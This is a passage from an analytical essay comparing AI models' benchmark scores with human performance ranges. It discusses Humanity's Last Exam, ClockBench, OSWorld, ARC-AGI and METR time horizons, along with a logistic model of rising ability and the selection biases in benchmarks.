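FutureHouse's finding has a small effect on the total because biology, medicine and chemistry make up only 18% of the exam. The makers' rate is the best available estimate for the whole exam, but it comes from a sample of only 200 questions, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 20%. The 26% is probably too high because it includes questions where the reviewers changed only the wording, and some where models had already matched the official answer. Adjusting for those matches at Gemini 3 Pro's rate of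 19% would raise the highest meaningful score from 74% to 79% and lower Mythos Preview's adjusted score from 87% to about 82%.

A score well above the limit would most likely mean that the model had seen the official answers, because it could reach that score only by reproducing the exam's mistakes. The makers plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models get close to the limit.

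The same limit applies to people, which makes the 90% claim even harder to believe. If experts dispute 15.4% of the official answers after discussing them, they probably wouldn't have given those answers on the exam, so a panel that knew everything would score about 85%. It could reach 90% only if the error rate were at the bottom of the plausible range and its members never made a mistake.

### Late to match experts, or early to pass every individual

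One possible comparison is with a panel of experts who each answer in their own field, as on GPQA Diamond, where OpenAI's recruited experts scored 69.7%. If a panel did equally well on the sound questions of Humanity's Last Exam, and the exam makers' estimated error rate is right, it would score about 59%. Deep Think was still below that in February 2026, and Mythos Preview passed it in April with tools. By this comparison, models reached expert level about 15 months after the exam's launch. If the panel could answer 80% of the sound questions, it would score about 68%, and no model in the table would have matched it.

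The history looks very different when models are compared with individuals. At the exam's launch, o1 scored higher than someone guessing would. A month later, deep research scored higher than a hypothetical mathematician who knows half of the exam's mathematics, although it could search the web and the mathematician couldn't. GPT-5 did the same without tools in August 2025. By February 2026, Deep Think was ahead of someone who knew all the mathematics and guessed at everything else. So models probably passed every individual's total score within 13 months of the launch, and perhaps within one or two. Gains since then have brought models closer to the combined knowledge of many specialists.

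The second account better matches how the human range is defined for the other benchmarks. On MATH and in chess, the top of the range was one person's score, not the combined score of a panel of specialists. The second account is also less sensitive to the missing data, since even very generous assumptions about one mathematician give a score below 50%, while plausible panel scores run from about 50% to the exam's limit.

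But a model can outscore a chemist on the whole exam by knowing some mathematics and still do worse on every chemistry question, so passing every individual on the total score is a weaker achievement than it sounds. Anyone deciding whether to ask the model or the chemist about a reaction needs to compare their chemistry scores. The panel comparison comes closer to that, and models were slow to catch up on it.

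The total is also a poor measure of how much individuals differ in ability. In the estimates above, a mathematician who knows all of mathematics scores four times as high as a chemist who knows all of chemistry, only because the makers accepted nearly six times as many mathematics questions. If the proportions were reversed, the same chemist would score near the top of the human range and the same mathematician near the bottom.

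## Whether the slow cases form a pattern

On Humanity's Last Exam, a different mix of subjects could move the same chemist from near the bottom of the human range to near the top, so one benchmark is weak evidence of how wide that range is. The slow cases so far come from only three families of tests. People also stayed ahead of AI models into late 2025 or 2026 on tests of reading clocks, using a computer, answering questions about scientific papers and mastering a card game.

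### More tests on which people stayed ahead

Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025 with 180 pictures of analogue clocks. According to Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026), five people read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of eleven AI models read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for the people and an hour for the best model. The test is harder than everyday clock reading. According to ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, test-takers must first decide whether a clock shows a possible time, then report everything on it, including any seconds and date.

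Scores rose quickly. After Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, the top score on ClockBench's leaderboard was 39.4%. Stanford HAI's 2026 report gives 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 66.7%, against a human score of 90.7%, so the gap had shrunk from 76 points to 24 in a year. The test has grown, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But The Decoder reports that Safar keeps the full set of clocks private, so models probably didn't improve by seeing the answers.

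Other visual tasks show similar progress and weakness. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding*, from June 2026, found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many image problems that the best models of 2025 could not. It still judged their geometric reasoning to be about as good as a young child's.

Computer use was once a slow case. OSWorld gives an agent 369 tasks on a real desktop, such as editing files or changing settings. Steel.dev lists the success rates in the original 2024 paper as 72.36% for people and 12.24% for the best model. Stanford HAI puts the best model at 66.3%, still six points below the human score. Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* lists 72.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for GPT-5.4, so models passed the human score in about March 2026, two years after the test appeared. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified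 Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and a specialised agent at 90.2%.

That date may be too early. The human score comes from the original test. XLANG Lab, which made the test, later fixed more than 300 problems in it, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. People would probably do better on the corrected version too, but the newer leaderboards still compare models with the old human score.

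XLANG Lab has also released a much harder version of the test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes on the original. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, react to a message that arrives halfway through, and ask the user about an inconsistency. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on the corrected original, completed 20.6% of the new tasks. It lost track of instructions, guessed when it should have asked the user, and often didn't check its work.

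The scoring rule makes a big difference here. According to Epoch AI, a task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and tasks average about 27 checkpoints. An agent that passed each checkpoint independently 95% of the time would complete 25% of such tasks. At 99%, it would complete 76%. Real failures cluster more than that, judging by the 54.8% that Opus 4.8 earned when XLANG Lab gave partial credit. OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is more likely a partial score than a completion rate, because the completion rate would have had to more than triple in three months. Annotators completed the tasks to check them, so patient people can evidently do them, but this doesn't measure how often ordinary users would succeed.

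In 2025, people scored 83.5% on PaperArena, which tests agents on questions about scientific papers, and the best agent scored 38.8%. The gap may have changed since then.

Models also do badly at Earthborne Rangers, a card game that Epoch AI turned into a benchmark. A playthrough takes people two to four hours, and mastering the game can take dozens of hours. Epoch AI let models play it 10 or 30 times, gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed far below an expert's score of 20 out of 21 and showed very little sign of learning from earlier games. Without a human beginner's score, it is unclear whether they were also below the human range.

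### A model with one rising ability

Models passed people on OSWorld after two years and on ARC-AGI-1 after five, and were still behind on ClockBench after one. It's tempting to conclude that each test measures a separate ability that improves at its own pace. But a single ability that rises steadily could also produce very different crossing times. Suppose that a model's score p on a test follows the curve

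p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − d)</sup>)

where C is the model's general ability, d is the test's difficulty and a is its steepness, meaning how strongly scores respond to ability. When C equals d, the model scores 50%.

The logit of a score h is ln(h/(1 − h)), the logarithm of the odds of success. Taking the logit of both sides of the equation gives logit(p) = a(C − d), which is a straight line. If C rises by g a year, the logit of the score rises by a·g a year. Going from a weak person's score h<sub>1</sub> to a strong person's score h<sub>2</sub> therefore takes

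crossing time = [logit(h<sub>2</sub>) − logit(h<sub>1</sub>)] / (a·g) years.

The difficulty d has dropped out. It affects when models enter the human range but not how long they stay there.

If a·g is 2, going from 70% to 81%, roughly the two expert averages on GPQA Diamond, takes 0.3 years. Going from 64% to 98%, roughly the crowd's average with three attempts and the best tester's score on ARC-AGI-1, takes 1.7 years. The last eight points take more than half of that time, because raising a score from 90% to 98% more than quintuples the odds of success. The table shows how both times change with steepness.

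| a·g (illustrative) | 70% to 81% | 64% to 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 1 | 0.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 0.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 4 | 0.15 years | 0.8 years |

One steadily rising ability could therefore produce uneven crossing times. Differences in the gap between the two human scores, and in how steeply a test's scores rise with ability, are enough to make one crossing take a few months and another several years.

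Several benchmarks also show a rise of roughly 2 logits per year. The next table gives the rate for each, calculated from two scores by dividing the rise in logits by the time between them. A rate of 2.2 would take a model from 50% to 90% in a year. The GPQA Diamond figure is adjusted for guessing, which the simple curve ignores.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Rise in logits per year |
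|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 12.2%, April 2024 | 75%, March 2026 | 1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.7%, March 2023 | 77.3%, September 2024 | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 8.0%, January 2025 | 48.4%, February 2026 | 2.2 |
| ARC-AGI-1, released models | 18%, September 2024 | 75%, November 2025 | 2.2 |
| ClockBench | 13.3%, September 2025 | 66.7%, September 2026 | 2.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0%, May 2025 | 52.9%, December 2025 | 6.2 |

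Two points are too few to show that scores follow this curve, and other pairs would give different rates. Still, five of the six rates are surprisingly close for such different tests. If ClockBench scores kept rising at the same rate, models would match people in about April 2027.

The calculation treats human scores as given. Placing people on the same ability scale as models gives a much stronger prediction. If a weak person had ability C<sub>1</sub> and a strong person C<sub>2</sub>, models would reach the weak person's level on every test on the same day, and the strong person's level (C<sub>2</sub> − C<sub>1</sub>)/g years later. Steepness would cancel out, because a steeper test would spread people's scores apart as much as it sped up the rise in models' scores.

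OpenAI's o3 models compared unevenly with people across tests. o3-preview scored above specialists on GPQA Diamond and above an online crowd on ARC-AGI-1. Yet the o3 that OpenAI released a few months later scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2 and read only 12.2% of the clocks on ClockBench. Some of the unevenness comes from comparing models with specialists on one test and ordinary adults on another. But comparing o3 with the same ordinary adults on every test would make its profile more uneven, because they do far worse than specialists on science questions. A single rising ability can therefore describe the models but not how they compare with people.

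### Where the model fails

ARC-AGI-1 scores rose much faster in late 2024 than the model allows. The model can account for years of scores near zero, because its curve is almost flat there. With a·g at 2, going from 0.1% to 1% takes more than a year. But scores rose from o1-preview's 18% to o3-preview's 75.7% in three months, a rate of 10.6 logits a year. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, the rate was about 0.4 logits a year if GPT-3's true score was 1%, and about 1 if it was 0.1%. A model with fixed steepness and steady progress can't produce both rates.

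Much of the jump disappears without o3-preview, which had expensive runs and was trained on ARC puzzles. Released models took 14 months to get from 18% to 75%, which is an ordinary rate. The slow years before 2024 remain unexplained. General ability may have started improving faster when developers introduced reasoning models, but progress should then have sped up on every test, in proportion to how steeply its scores rise with general ability.

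A single ability also can't explain why the order of models reverses between tests, since the more able model should score higher on every test, apart from chance. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and has a record 170 on mathematics, but it trails 164 to 167 on software engineering.

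Those gaps are small, but ClockBench has larger ones. On its earlier leaderboard, the version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4%, and the version that reasons first scored 14.4%. GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8%, while GPT-5 Pro, which is more powerful on most tests, scored 11.1%. Whatever made the reasoning versions better at mathematics didn't help them read clocks, and may have made them worse at it.

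### Whether one factor explains most differences in scores

How much these reversals matter depends on how common they are. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models. The first such sum captured about half of the variation. Every benchmark had a positive weight in it, so models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest.

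Half the variation is a lot for one number to explain across dozens of tests, but it isn't most of it. The true figure might be lower, because many models had no scores on many of the tests. Epoch AI filled the gaps with scores from similar cases, which tends to make the data look more orderly than they are. But some of the remaining half is noise, which a second ability wouldn't explain either.

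Only one other component stood out, and only barely. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents, including on OSWorld, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI takes this as slight evidence that developers shape what their models are good at, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents that write code.

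Rank correlations give a similar result. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between two tests' rankings of the same models. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two models picked at random will rank in the same order on both tests about three times in four. The correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category and 0.68 for tests in different ones, so rankings on a mathematics test predict rankings on a coding test nearly as well as they predict rankings on another mathematics test.

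Time accounts for part of this agreement. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so a benchmark that covers several years will correlate strongly with others even if the benchmarks rank current models differently. This matters less for the simple model, which describes progress over time, than for predicting which of two current models will do better at a job.

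The index also supports the assumption of steady progress. Epoch AI gives GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 about 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of 15 points a year. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 in September fits the same rate. The benchmarks also vary in steepness, as the model requires. Epoch AI fits a curve to each benchmark and expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly, while those with shallow curves can separate AI models over a wider range of ability.

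None of this shows that models have one underlying ability. Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on them all at once because customers want them all. An unusual test that no developer had prepared for would help distinguish the two.

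ClockBench came close to being such a test in 2025, and its results favoured the contingent world. GPT-5 Pro was among the best models on Epoch AI's index but among the weaker ones at reading clocks. The rapid progress since then fits either world, because developers may have trained models on clocks, or clock reading may have improved along with everything else. These analyses compare models only with each other, so even a very strong common factor wouldn't put people on the same scale.

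### Time horizons by field

METR's study of time horizons does use human data, because it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it. It uses the same curve as the simple model, with the logarithm of that time as the difficulty. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied this method to nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human times and find scores for many models, and ran almost no new tests.

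| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

On computer use, models were about two years behind but improving at the same pace. Their horizon was 50 times shorter, which is between five and six doublings, and at four months each those take nearly two years. In the simple model, a harder test of the same steepness would show this pattern. Later OSWorld results also roughly fit, since models passed the human score there about 18 months after o1 passed OpenAI's experts on GPQA Diamond.

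Self-driving started from a different place and improved more slowly. This counts against the idea that AI as a whole improves at a single pace. It doesn't refute the idea of one rising ability in general language models, because Tesla's software isn't one of them.

The computer-use result is also uncertain. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and it estimated human times from the length of demonstrations. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused much of the lag. OSWorld's makers had traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks, which are weak evidence about a model's ability to plan.

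Longer tasks aren't always harder for AI. The time people needed for competitive programming problems predicted models' success well, but the length of a video barely affected how well models answered questions about it. That is partly because people can skip through a video, so its length is a poor measure of how long they need. *OSWorld 2.0* offers better evidence, because XLANG Lab estimated working times for its tasks and found that agents often failed at ones people find easy. If different tasks within a benchmark are hard for people and for models, a total score hides much of that unevenness.

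### How the choice of tests distorts the record

These benchmarks are not a random sample of what people can do. Researchers write hard tests because current models fail them, and they stop running tests that models have mastered. Epoch AI also suspects that a benchmark gets more attention when the best models do badly on it.

This can make slow crossing look much more common than it is. Suppose researchers publish one fast test and one slow test every month, and models need six months to pass people on the fast ones and five years on the slow ones. After five years, people will still be ahead on six fast tests and 60 slow ones. Anyone who studies only those 66 tests will find that 91% of them are slow, although half of all the tests published were fast.

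Test-makers also decide how far behind models start. The Decoder mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on reading dashboards that included clocks and gauges. On ClockBench it scored 5%. Both results are genuine, but only the second looks far below the human range. Nobody would publish a benchmark of long multiplication, because machines have been far ahead of people at it for decades.

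Choosing questions that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, can also exaggerate later progress. Scores start artificially low, and the next models get some of those questions right without being much better in general.

The need to score answers creates a stronger bias towards fast crossing. METR warns that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve models on them through reinforcement learning. Illingworth gives the example of reading clocks, where every clock face has a right answer and anyone can generate as many labelled pictures as they like. Management and nursing, which METR names as the most common highly paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear in benchmarks.

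Robotics shows how large this bias could be. Stanford HAI reports a success rate of 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. In real households, robots succeeded at only 12% of tasks. The tasks differ, so the setting doesn't explain the whole gap, but someone who looked only at the easy-to-run test would greatly overestimate how close robots are to people.

It's hard to say which bias is larger. Measuring them would require choosing tasks before knowing how models do on them, for instance by sampling from what people do at work, and then testing people and models on all of them for years. Epoch AI's test of its own staff's work is a step towards this, but Epoch AI dropped the chart-making task that a model could usually do, so its test also came to favour tasks on which people were ahead.

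### The cases compared

The table below shows how long models stayed below the human range, counting from each benchmark's launch or, for chess and ImageNet, from the first programs. A short time inside the range favours the narrow-range claim, and a long time favours the wide-range view. If models that already beat experts on other tasks score low on tasks that ordinary people find easy, that favours the view that there is no single range. The time models took to reach the range and the time they took to cross it can therefore favour different views, even on the same benchmark.

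The longest crossing was in chess, where programmers built systems for that single task. General models crossed the human range in less than two years on every test with at least a rough estimate for both ends of the range, except perhaps MATH. The human data are the weak point, because several recent tests have only a single average for reference. That is enough to date when models passed a typical person, but not to measure how long they stayed within the human range.

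| Case | Time below the range | Time inside the range | Baseline used | View favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | typical beginner to world champion | wide |
| ImageNet | over 14 years | 3 years | median of five untrained people to trained annotator | narrow |
| MATH | unclear | up to 3.5 years | weakest to best of six students | narrow, weakly |
| GPQA Diamond | none after launch | 18 to 21 months | experts from other fields to specialists' average | narrow |
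| ARC-AGI-1 | 5 years 1 month | over 11 months, perhaps 21 | crowd's average to two best testers | no single range (wait), narrow (crossing) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | about 9 months | unknown | average tester | no single range |
| ARC-AGI-3 | just over 5 months | almost none with provider adapter, over 3 months without | average tester to 100% reference | no single range (wait), narrow (crossing with adapter) |
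| RE-Bench, 32 hours | none after launch | unknown | best of four expert attempts | wide, weakly |
| Humanity's Last Exam, individuals | none after launch | up to 13 months | estimates, from a guesser to a mathematician | narrow, weakly |
| Humanity's Last Exam, panel | none after launch | about 15 months | estimates, from a guesser to a panel of specialists | none clearly |
| ClockBench | at least 12 months below average | unknown | average of five people | no single range |
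| OSWorld | about 2 years below average | unknown | one overall human success rate | none clearly |
| PaperArena | unknown | unknown | one human score from 2025 | none clearly |
| Earthborne Rangers | unknown | unknown | one expert score | no single range, weakly |
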